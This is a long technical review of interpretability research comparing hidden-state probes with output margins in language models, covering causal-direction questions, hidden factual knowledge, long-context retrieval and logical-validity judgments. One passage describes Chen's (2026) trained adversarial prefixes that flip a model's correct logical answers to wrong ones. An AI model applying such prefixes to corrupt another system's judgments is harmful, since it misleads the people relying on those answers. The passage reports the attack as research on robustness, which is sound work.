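The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. Across 30 pairs, the average divergence between the forward and reversed questions was 0.172, and erasing *v* reduced it by 96.3%. Erasing a random direction had almost no effect, and erasing a direction derived from nonsense questions reduced the divergence by 31.7%.

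The direction *v* does affect the output. But the researchers built *v* from the differences between paired questions and removed it at the last of the model's 28 blocks, after which only rescaling and the readout remain. Removing the largest difference between two states at that point unsurprisingly makes their outputs similar. The result does not show that the model uses *v* to reach correct answers, which would require checking how erasure affects accuracy. The researchers also tried LEACE, which removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a label, and it reduced the divergence by only 21.6%. This suggests that the information the probe uses does not account for most of the difference between the two outputs.

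In the second intervention, Ding and Zhang changed only the hidden state's component along *v*. Moving this component to the average for common-sense questions raised accuracy on the 80 conflicting questions from 50.0% to 51.2%, a gain of one question. A much larger shift lowered accuracy to 48.7%. They rightly call this inconclusive, since 80 questions are too few to detect changes of less than about ten points.

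The design also made a change unlikely. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), such a patch works only if the two inputs differ along the chosen direction and the direction is causally connected to the output. Here the averages along that direction for common-sense and conflicting questions were 26.3 and 24.1, only about half a standard deviation apart. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the effect, because a push towards YES corrects some answers and makes others wrong. The rate of YES answers would show such a push more clearly, but it rose only from 67.5% to 71.3% with the largest shift. A fairer test would give each forward question the value from its reversed partner, because *v* separates those two.

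In the third intervention, Ding and Zhang took 42 conflicting questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and replaced the hidden state at the last position with one from a common-sense question that the model had answered correctly. In nearly every case, the donor question had the same type of causal structure as the original. The model then answered 24 of the 42 correctly, or 57.1%. It got 13 right when the states came from randomly chosen questions, and eight when they instead added the average difference between donor and recipient states.

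They infer that the donor's state contains enough information to correct more than half of the errors. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a patched state carries everything the model computed for the donor question up to that layer. At the last block and the last position, the patched state is the readout's entire input, so the model must give the donor's answer, whatever the recipient question was.

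The 24 successes are therefore cases where the right answer to one question also happened to be right for another. With only two possible answers, about half would match by chance, and the 95% confidence interval of 43% to 71% includes 50%. The lower score with random states may only reflect how often those states led to YES. A patch in a middle layer would be more informative, because later layers would still have to combine the donor's state with the recipient's story.

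### Other ways of asking

Ding and Zhang got much better answers from the same models by changing the format. They asked about conflicting items whose story supports the forward direction, so the right answer was always YES, or the forward arrow.

| Format | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| YES or NO, asking about the "real" cause | 11% | 24% |
| YES or NO, asking whether one thing caused the other | 26% | 69% |
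| Stating the direction with an arrow | 71% | 98% |
| Choosing between the two directions as A or B | 99% | 100% |

They conclude that the models have the right causal direction and fail only when putting it into words. The models' choices between A and B are evidence that they register the direction. The right option was always A, so the models might have preferred that letter, but such a preference cannot also explain why Qwen2.5-7B scored below 40% when A stood for "Yes, it causes it" and B for "No, it does not".

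But the formats also test different things. A model can choose "ear shape affects lung tar" over the reverse as the better fit for a story without affirming that ear shape affects lung tar at all. Only the YES/NO question requires it to affirm the claim. The word "real" makes that harder, because a reader could take the question to be about the world rather than the story. The low scores for that wording may partly reflect a reasonable interpretation of an odd question.

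Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found similar results with stories in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*. They wrote stories in which, for example, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes someone happier. GPT-4o did well on stories that agreed with its general knowledge and poorly on stories that contradicted it. When GPT-4o extracted the whole causal chain and the researchers read the answer off it, accuracy on the contradictory stories was about as high as on the others. In a related experiment, with stories that mentioned effects before causes, the benefit of extracting the chain disappeared when GPT-4o had to answer from both its own chain and the story.

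Ding and Zhang also fed a model's correct choice of direction back to it as a sentence, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered YES only 11% of the time. Worked examples with written reasoning raised the figure to 79%, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 83%. But the right answer to these questions is always YES, so anything that makes a model say YES more often looks like an improvement. The reversed questions would show whether the model had become more sensitive to the evidence or only more likely to say YES.

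The same problem affects Ding and Zhang's attempt at recalibration. They used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic function to the answer margin and in effect moves the threshold. The calibration items were perfectly separable, so the fit collapsed into a step at a margin of about −6.15. Ding and Zhang dismiss this as a degenerate result that only shifts the threshold. But if the calibration set included items whose supported answer was YES and items whose supported answer was NO, perfect separation means that every YES item had a higher margin than every NO item. The model would then have ranked the items perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, and its threshold would have been about six units too high. Ding and Zhang may have missed this explanation, the simplest one for their result, because they compare answers by accuracy and by the rate of YES, and not by how well the margins rank the questions.

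A model's confidence also does not reveal where an error arose, because a confident wrong answer could come from the answer format or from how the model represents causes. Qwen2.5-14B put more than 97% of the probability on one of the two answers for 72.5% of the items, but was right on only 45.0%. Ding and Zhang take such confident errors as evidence of a problem with the answer format. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked models to identify causal relations in text. They found that a Qwen model was over 95% confident but 32.8% accurate, and concluded that the models lack a structured representation of causes.

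### Whether common sense is to blame

Ding and Zhang expected the gap to be largest where evidence and common sense conflict. For Qwen2.5-7B it was only slightly larger there, at about 49 points compared with 44 without conflict. The model answered 50.0% of the conflicting questions correctly and 53.7% of the common-sense ones, a difference of three questions out of 80. If a common-sense prior outweighed the evidence, as in the odds example with the gazebo, the model should have answered well wherever the two agreed, but it got nearly half of those questions wrong.

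Other work on CLadder confirms that small models struggle even when the evidence does not conflict with common sense. Yu and Zhou found that Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B scored between 49% and 64% on common-sense questions, depending on question type. When invented words replaced the familiar ones, Qwen2.5-7B answered NO to every question about the effect of an intervention, and Mistral-7B answered YES to 92% of them. Models have no common-sense beliefs about invented words, so these biases must have another source.

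The conflicting questions also contradict common sense less directly than the smoking example suggests. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) reports that CLadder's anti-commonsense items replace one variable with an unrelated one, so that ear shape affects tar deposits or the full moon affects vaccination rates. Someone relying on common sense would see no connection and would answer NO to most questions about whether one thing raises or lowers the chance of another. Seven of the nine models did the opposite, answering YES at least 70% of the time. Always answering NO would have been correct on 52.5% of the 80 questions.

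The conflict with common sense seems to make little difference in models that do well on the benchmark. Vamosi and Forkert, who mainly studied debates between models, list the following scores from before any debate.

| Model | Common-sense questions | Anti-commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.6% | 79.4% |

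The prompt for Qwen3 and DeepSeek warned that answers might contradict common sense, which may have helped them.

Familiar words do influence answers, however. Yu and Zhou replaced names such as "smoking" with placeholders such as X1 and kept the numbers the same. Across five models, accuracy on questions about interventions fell by 7.6 points on average, while accuracy on questions about association did not change. Accuracy fell most on topics about which people have strong causal beliefs, by 21.3 points for vaccines and 12.1 for smoking. Part of the drop may come from clumsy substitutions, since one question became "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" Still, the pattern across topics suggests that the models relied on existing associations with the words.

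Research on other tasks has found mixed results on how often a model's stored knowledge overrides the prompt. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict between the two lowered the accuracy of every model it tested, except on tasks that required no knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that when a prompt supplied a single source of information, four of five models followed it at least 94% of the time, even on the facts they were most certain about. A strong prior therefore does not automatically override a plain statement in the prompt, and a claim that it did so in a particular case needs evidence.

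For the 80 questions behind the headline result, general biases towards YES or NO and question difficulty explain the answers better than common sense does. The case for a prior is stronger when the question is whether one thing caused another, because the models can pick the right direction and still answer NO. Even there, the non-instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B answered YES to only 38.8% of the items that agreed with common sense, compared with 31.2% of those that conflicted with it. Most of its tendency to answer NO was therefore present even when common sense supported YES.

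## Facts a model ranks correctly but does not generate

A model can fail a question such as "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" because it never generates the right name, whereas a YES/NO question supplies both possible answers. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma-2-9B gives the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to illustrate "hidden knowledge", meaning facts that can be read from a model's hidden states better than from its output probabilities.

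### Knowledge as a ranking

To measure knowledge of a fact, they collect plausible answers to a question, label each one correct or incorrect, and compute a score for each from the model. They then define

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

A *K* of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, though the experiments used only one phrasing.

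*K* is the AUC within a single question, so a misplaced threshold can't lower it. A model's general confidence about a question can't raise it either, because that confidence applies equally to all the candidate answers.

The score can be computed from the model's output probabilities (an outside score) or from its hidden states (an inside score). The first outside score is the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The second adjusts this probability for length. For the third, the researchers ask the model whether a candidate answer is correct and use the probability of an affirmative response. The inside score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and the candidate. The table shows three of these scores for the Volvo question.

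| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

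Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so three pairs are ranked correctly. When the model judges the candidates, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three and "Volvo" above two, for a total of five. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a correct ranking. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although it scores every candidate below 0.5 and would reject them all as a yes/no classifier.

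A high *K* does not guarantee a correct choice. A score that ranked "BMW" first and the two Volvo answers next would order six of the eight pairs correctly, but the top-ranked answer would still be wrong.

### The size of the gap

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, and a separate model compared these with the reference answer. For 64% of questions, the tested model had not produced the reference answer, so they added it to the candidates.

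The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any of the three outside scores, for every model and type of question. On average, it ranked 40% more pairs correctly than the best outside score, so if that score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. This relative gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, chosen to contain nothing that would help with the test facts. At telling correct answers from incorrect ones, the probe on hidden states scored 64%, while classifiers trained on the same examples but given only word counts or averaged word vectors scored about 50%. The probe therefore did not learn the facts from its training set, but those baselines are poorly suited to detecting words shared by a question and its answer. For example, spouses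 often share a surname, and "Volvo" appears in both the question and the correct answer above. A baseline that counted shared words would show how much they help.

As in the number comparisons, the probe was trained on labelled examples and the outside scores were not. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better inside score may exist, but they tried only three outside scores, so a better one of those may exist too. Asking the model to judge each candidate was always the best of the three, and it worked well enough in Llama to explain that model's small gap. Villuri and colleagues likewise found that much of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the logits.

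### What repeated sampling adds

When a single greedy answer is wrong, the correct one might have had a probability of 40% or one in a million, and repeated sampling distinguishes these cases. A different rule for choosing among outputs could fix the error if the correct answer turns up often, but if it never turns up, the cause must lie earlier, in the layers or the readout. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models.

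| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.2% |
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Highest generation probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 32.0% |
| A correct sample whenever there is one | 44.3% |

Choosing the likeliest whole answer instead of the likeliest token at each step raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, so greedy decoding caused few of the errors. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy by 2.5 points, the 12% relative improvement that Gekhman and colleagues report. The models produced at least one correct answer for 44.3% of questions, but the probe picked a wrong answer for nearly half of those.

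For the other 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. If a model answers correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, it misses *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.3%, the probability of 1,000 misses in a row is 5%, so the model probably generates correct answers to these questions less than 0.3% of the time. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated a correct one. This fell to 7.2% when the reference answer was also required to have a generation probability below 1%.

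Chance can't explain a figure that high, because spouse questions had more than 200 different candidates on average and a random ranking would rarely put the reference answer first. But the reference answers came from a database and the other candidates from sampling, so the probe may have learned to score neatly written names higher. It was trained to score the model's greedy answers above incorrect ones sampled at high temperatures, which can be garbled. Neatness alone would not put the reference answer above the model's own greedy answer, so it is at most part of the explanation. One could check by adding another question's correct answer to the candidates and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

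The probe reads the hidden state after the model has received the candidate answer, which is a larger problem for locating the error. Supplying "Volvo Buses" gives the model a cue that it lacked when it answered "BMW". The result shows that the model can recognise the right answer. A decision-time failure requires the hidden states to contain that answer while the model is generating the wrong one, which the result does not show. Researchers could test for this by probing the last position of the question, before any candidate appears.

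### Recognition and recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only the answers of 13 models to distinguish storing a fact from recalling it. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could answer four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first.

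The definitions create part of this gap, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests for encoding but all four for knowledge. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would appear to encode 99% of facts and know 66%. This objection applies less to the results for reversed questions. Most models were worse at naming the band that first played at a certain club than at naming the club where the band first played, but the reversed questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparent hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on context.

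Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that reasoning-trained models could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning also helps models reach answers they rarely produce without it, even over many samples. With Qwen3-32B, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer among many samples, although most of the questions needed only one fact.

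Some of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A single copy of the phrase helped less. With reasoning switched off, giving the model a short list of related facts from its own reasoning recovered most of the benefit. *Inside-Out* asked its models for the name alone, without reasoning, so they might have generated some of the missing answers if they had reasoned first.

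### Where in an answer the signal sits

Earlier studies trained probes to detect whether an answer was correct. Servedio et al. (2025) criticise many such studies for using unrealistic synthetic statements. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by letting four models answer freely, and found the strongest signal of correctness at the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

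For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the exact answer and 0.71 at the last generated token. The best AUC for a score computed from the logits was 0.75. The probe's advantage was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the logits.

At the end of the question, the model has not yet written an answer, so a signal there may mostly reflect how likely the model is to answer correctly. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted from the first output token whether a model's answer would be correct, with about 75% accuracy. The improvement over always guessing the more common label varied by model. On trivia questions, their hidden-state classifier scored 78.5% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 73.5% for this baseline, and 78.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 56.7%.

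Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Apart from refusals, a model might:

- answer correctly at least half the time
- repeat the same wrong answer at least half the time
- produce a correct and an incorrect answer about equally often
- give more than ten different answers.

A probe using the hidden states of the greedy answer identified scattered guessing with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90, but repetition of the same wrong answer with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.67. Thirty samples are too few to show that a model cannot produce an answer, since one with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all thirty about 4% of the time.

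When the probe chose among the 30 samples, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some categories where the model did not favour the correct answer. It barely changed where the model was already mostly right. (The paper includes among the large gains a category in which the correct answer never appears, but no method of choosing could help there, so this is probably a labelling error.)

Probes transferred poorly between the ten datasets. Most transfer scores were above 0.5, but Orgad and colleagues reported the larger of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC, which cannot fall below 0.5. After they subtracted the score available from the logits, little was left except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Correctness Is a Direction* that the directions for correctness on different benchmarks were nearly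 at right angles in two of three small models. A probe that detects factual errors therefore may not detect errors of logic.

### Information in a long prompt

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the phrase "know but don't tell". In one task, models received 100 pairs of random identifiers and had to give the partner of one identifier. In the other, they received 30 documents and a question that only one document could answer. A probe at the last position predicted where the relevant item was. In the identifier task, the probe was almost perfect at some layer, even when the model answered wrongly. In the document task, the model's answers were less accurate when the probe did best at a later layer.

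The probe only had to give the item's position, while the model had to copy a long identifier or extract an answer from a document. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating information is different from being able to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) offers better evidence that using the information is a separate difficulty. Models that could reproduce all the relevant information from a long prompt still failed at problems they could solve when the prompt was short.

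Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (*Legible Failures*, 2026) probed for the answer itself. Their prompts paired eight names with eight actions, added random filler, and asked which action belonged to one of the names. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still found the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. The probe's prediction also tended to change when only the name in the question changed, so it wasn't just detecting which words were present. Since the probe read the hidden state before the model answered, these errors are closer to decision-time failures than anything in *Inside-Out*.

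Even so, the probe missed about two-thirds of the errors. It would be useful to compare the probe's answer with the model's second choice. If the second choice is often correct, the logits already contain much of what the probe finds. In a version with six pairs, the researchers also steered the hidden state towards the probe's answer, and accuracy rose by an average of 16.8 points across eight models. But this kind of steering can also impose an answer chosen by the researchers, so the gain does not show that the model would have used the probed information without steering.

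### From recalled facts to reasoning

A model has to retrieve a fact about a bus manufacturer from its weights, whereas it has to work out the answer to a logic problem from the prompt. If the only possible answers are YES and NO, neither answer is hard to find, and repeated sampling would only estimate what the answer margin already shows. The yes/no tests of causes and verbs therefore have no close parallel to the answers in *Inside-Out* that the model never generates.

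Ranking answers to a reasoning problem differs from ranking facts because the model may check each proposed conclusion against the premises, which can be easier than deriving it. A probe could then detect the result of a check that the model did not perform when it produced its own answer. Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on a model's own states had an advantage, but this did not extend consistently to mathematics, so those states may also contain less private information about errors in reasoning.

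In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out that a wrong answer after long written reasoning can have several causes. The problem may be beyond the model, another attempt may succeed, or one bad step may have ruined an otherwise recoverable solution. Repeatedly continuing the solution from different steps can distinguish these causes, but it takes extra computation. Probes on two reasoning models could detect wrong answers, but changing the probes' training design reversed how they ordered two of the kinds of failure, even with the same hidden states.

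## Checking logical conclusions: a correct ranking behind a misplaced threshold

When a model only has to answer YES or NO, its errors can't come from failing to generate the right name, so they are easier to trace. Villuri and colleagues used such questions because features of the visible text had explained the probes' success on written conclusions. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each one followed from a list of premises. Half of them did not, but the model answered YES every time. A linear probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, and the model's own answer margin, which needs no training, did so with an AUC of 0.887.

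### One edit per conclusion

The arguments came from *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2026), whose corpus contains 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subject areas. For each of the 600 arguments, the model judged the true conclusion and a *foil*, a copy of that conclusion with one edit that made it invalid. In an argument about software, for example, the foil had the same words as the true conclusion but with an application and a module swapped.

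Most foils were cruder than that. Of the 600 foils, 527 reversed the polarity of a statement, for instance by negating it, while 46 named the wrong entity and 27 swapped parts of two clauses. A language model wrote these foils, so Villuri and colleagues generated another 503 with fixed rules, such as negating the main clause or turning "some" into "all". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of those too.

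Reversing the order of the options made no difference, but accuracy fell to 38% when the question was negated, which makes YES the right answer for a foil. Of the model's 40 NO answers, 32 were to foils. (These figures imply a sample of about 200 questions.) The content of the conclusions therefore influenced the answers somewhat, but the model seems to have ignored the negation.

On structures held out of training, the probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, and its AUC was at least 0.90 on every structure. Counting the words a conclusion shares with its premises gave an AUC of 0.759, and a separate text-embedding model reached 0.642. The probe's AUC was at most 0.60 through layer 4 and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16, which suggests that the network computes the distinction rather than just carrying it over from the wording.

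They also report that a probe trained on Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.990 on the hidden states of Phi-3.5-mini, and infer that the two models share the computation. But a probe trained on Qwen's hidden states, which have 1,024 numbers, can't be applied to Phi's, which have 3,072. They probably trained a new probe on Phi's states, in which case the result shows only that Phi also separates the conclusions.

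### From hidden state to margin to answer

In a forced choice, the final hidden state determines the margin, and the sign of the margin determines the answer. Each step can lose information about validity but can't add any. So the best possible prediction of validity from the answers can't be better than the best from the margins, which can't be better than the best from the hidden states.

When a model's answers carry no information about validity, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin's AUC with a probe's AUC to find where that information is lost.

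| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What they expect to repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing |

The last entry is too strong, because a model that writes out its reasoning first may work out a verdict it had not computed before.

The main diagnosis for Qwen3-0.6B is miscalibration. All 1,200 margins were positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The best threshold was 2.93 logits, which makes one standard deviation about 0.64 logits. The odds in favour of YES were therefore about 19 to 1 on a typical item, and still about 10 to 1 on an item one standard deviation below average.

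The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart (*d′*). At that distance, the bell-curve model from the earlier worked example gives an AUC of 0.89 and a best possible accuracy of 81%, almost exactly what the researchers measured.

Concealment accounts for a smaller part of the loss. The probe's direction separated the two groups by 2.28 standard deviations, and the model's own readout achieved about 75% of that separation. The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the readout's (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.096). The cosine between the readout direction and the line joining the two groups' averages was only 0.19, which on its own would have suggested a badly misaligned readout.

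The comparison is slightly uneven, because the probe for this model read the hidden state at the emitted word YES, one position after the state that produced the margin. The word was the same every time, so it could not help the probe, but the model had one more position to process the question. The researchers plotted the probe's accuracy at both positions and describe a plateau of 0.95 to 0.96, so the extra position probably matters little.

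Any study that finds near-perfect probe accuracy alongside near-chance answers needs the same comparison, because without the AUC of the margin, the gap could be miscalibration or concealment. Sudheendra and Srivastava's *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026), cited in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), is about a gap of this kind between representations of logical validity and behaviour.

### Moving the threshold

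If one misplaced threshold causes most of the errors, moving it should correct them. Villuri and colleagues tried this in several ways and compared the results with two common prompting methods.

| Change to Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Threshold estimated from placeholder inputs | 55.9% |
| Threshold fitted to labelled examples | 81.0% |
| Threshold placed at the median margin | 81.0% |
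| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4% |
| Written reasoning, up to 2,048 tokens | 90.2% |

They fitted the threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, so they never tested a threshold on the conclusions used to fit it. The fitted value barely varied from one round to the next. Placing the threshold at the median worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it relies on knowing that half the conclusions are valid. If 90% were valid, the median threshold would still classify half as invalid, and accuracy could not exceed 60%.

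The worked examples had much the same effect as moving the threshold. On the same 1,120 items, they shifted the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. This is good evidence that the examples mainly recentred the margins and taught the model little about logic. But they also reordered many items, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without examples was 0.79. The two repairs may therefore correct different items, although the researchers in one place call them the same intervention.

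With written reasoning, the model scored 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins gets much beyond 81%, so the model must have separated valid from invalid conclusions better than those margins did. Its score is close to the probe's 89.8%, but this does not show that reasoning retrieves the information the probe reads, because the model may have worked out the verdict again from the premises.

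The evidence suggests that the preference for YES arises before the last stage of training, in which developers reward models for responses that people like. Before that stage, Qwen3-0.6B already had margins 2.6 standard deviations above zero and answered YES to nearly everything, with a margin AUC of 0.91. The corresponding 4-billion-parameter version was almost centred, at −0.2 standard deviations, and scored 91.4%.

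### Earlier work on label bias

Researchers knew about biases of this kind well before they connected them with probes. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that a model's predictions shift with the order of the examples in its prompt and with how often each label appears among them. To estimate the bias, they gave the model an input without content, such as a placeholder where the question should be, and then adjusted the scores to compensate. For a yes/no question, a simple version of the correction is

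corrected margin = *m*(question) − *m*(placeholder)

In the same year, Holtzman, West and colleagues described *surface form competition*, in which a valid answer loses because its probability is split among several ways of wording it. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" split probability like this in the question about the B58. Later studies found that models favour certain positions in multiple-choice questions (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and that label bias persists across hundreds of tasks even after attempts to remove it (Reif and Schwartz, 2024).

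The papers in this literature correct the model's output without examining its internals. Villuri and colleagues also measure how much information about the right answer the bias obscures. They found that the placeholder method did little to help Qwen3-0.6B. The method's estimate of the bias differed by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder, so the preference for YES seems to depend on the model having a real conclusion to judge.

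### Ninety prompts and some arbitrary labels

To check whether the misplaced threshold was a quirk of one prompt, Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with three phrasings of the question, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 configurations. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero in either direction, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Accuracy was at chance once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations.

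Part of this result is arithmetic, because with equal numbers of valid and invalid conclusions, a model that ranks them equally well on every prompt must lose accuracy as its margins drift to one side. The informative finding is that the ranking stayed fairly stable. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy varied between 87% and 92% over 18 prompts, while its margin AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, refitting the threshold for each prompt cut the standard deviation of accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2. SmolLM2, the weakest of the five models, was an exception. The wording also affected its ranking, with margin AUC ranging from 0.60 to 0.82.

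A threshold fitted to one phrasing is therefore of limited use for another. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% when the offsets were two standard deviations apart.

The other 30 configurations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not. With one order of the options, the margin AUC of the 4-billion-parameter model dropped to 0.03. The model ranked almost every invalid conclusion above almost every valid one, and no threshold can correct a reversed ranking. The researchers call this a failure to connect the verdict to the symbol. It falls outside their three diagnoses because an AUC of 0.03 is as informative as one of 0.97. Swapping the two answers would correct the ranking, but someone would first have to find out which prompts reverse it.

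Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, did roughly the opposite of repairing a threshold. Chen took models that judged simple syllogisms correctly and trained prefixes, short sequences of vectors placed before the prompt, to turn their correct answers into wrong ones. On logical forms not covered in training, the prefixes reversed 72% to 90% of the targeted answers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Almost all the other answers stayed correct, but only because the wrong answer for the targeted items was the right one for the rest. Overall, the model gave that answer to 96% to 99% of the items it had previously judged correctly.

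The prefixes made a competent model give nearly the same answer to everything. When Chen varied which of the letters A and B stood for each verdict, the answers still favoured the same verdict, whichever letter stood for it. In two Qwen models, formulas based on the original margin often predicted which answers would flip but generally not how far the margins would move, so the prefixes did not simply add a constant to every margin. The main results come from only six logical forms for each type of reversal.

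### Larger models

Villuri and colleagues ran the original prompt on larger versions of Qwen3, where the threshold problem disappeared and a different one appeared.

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, free-form answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
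| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

When the largest model could write anything, 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and it was right on 93.7% of the rest. The researchers credit calibration with raising accuracy from 84.8% to 94.2%, but the forced choice reaches 94.3% without a fitted threshold, so the improvement comes from reading the margin instead of the text.

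In the two larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin shrinks to about 0.01, which is barely distinguishable from zero. A probe trained on other structures still correctly judged 52 (63.4%) of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged. But its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, so it must have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model got right. These figures don't show how to tell in advance whether to trust the probe or the model.

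### Logic or plausibility

The probe could succeed by detecting whether a conclusion follows from its premises, as the word "verdict" suggests, or by detecting whether the conclusion sounds plausible. Plausibility could help because negating a true statement often produces an odd one. To distinguish these explanations, Villuri and colleagues trained one probe on inputs without premises and another on inputs with the premises of a different argument.

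| Input to the model | Probe AUC |
|---|---|
| Conclusion with its own premises | 0.962 |
| Conclusion with another argument's premises | 0.828 |
| Conclusion alone | 0.817 |

Given only the conclusion, the probe gets more than two-thirds of the way from guessing to its full score. How much the premises add depends on the type of foil. For negated conclusions, the probe reached 0.933 without the premises. For foils that swapped the roles of two things, so that both versions are ordinary sentences made of the same words, it reached only 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them. Role swaps are therefore the best evidence that the model represents something about validity, but there were only 46 of them. Polarity reversals, where plausibility helps most, make up 88% of the foils behind the headline figure.

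The researchers applied this control to the probe but not to the margin. The margin's AUC of 0.887 is not far above the 0.817 that a probe gets from the conclusion alone, so some of the 81% accuracy after the threshold repair may reflect how plausible the conclusions sound.

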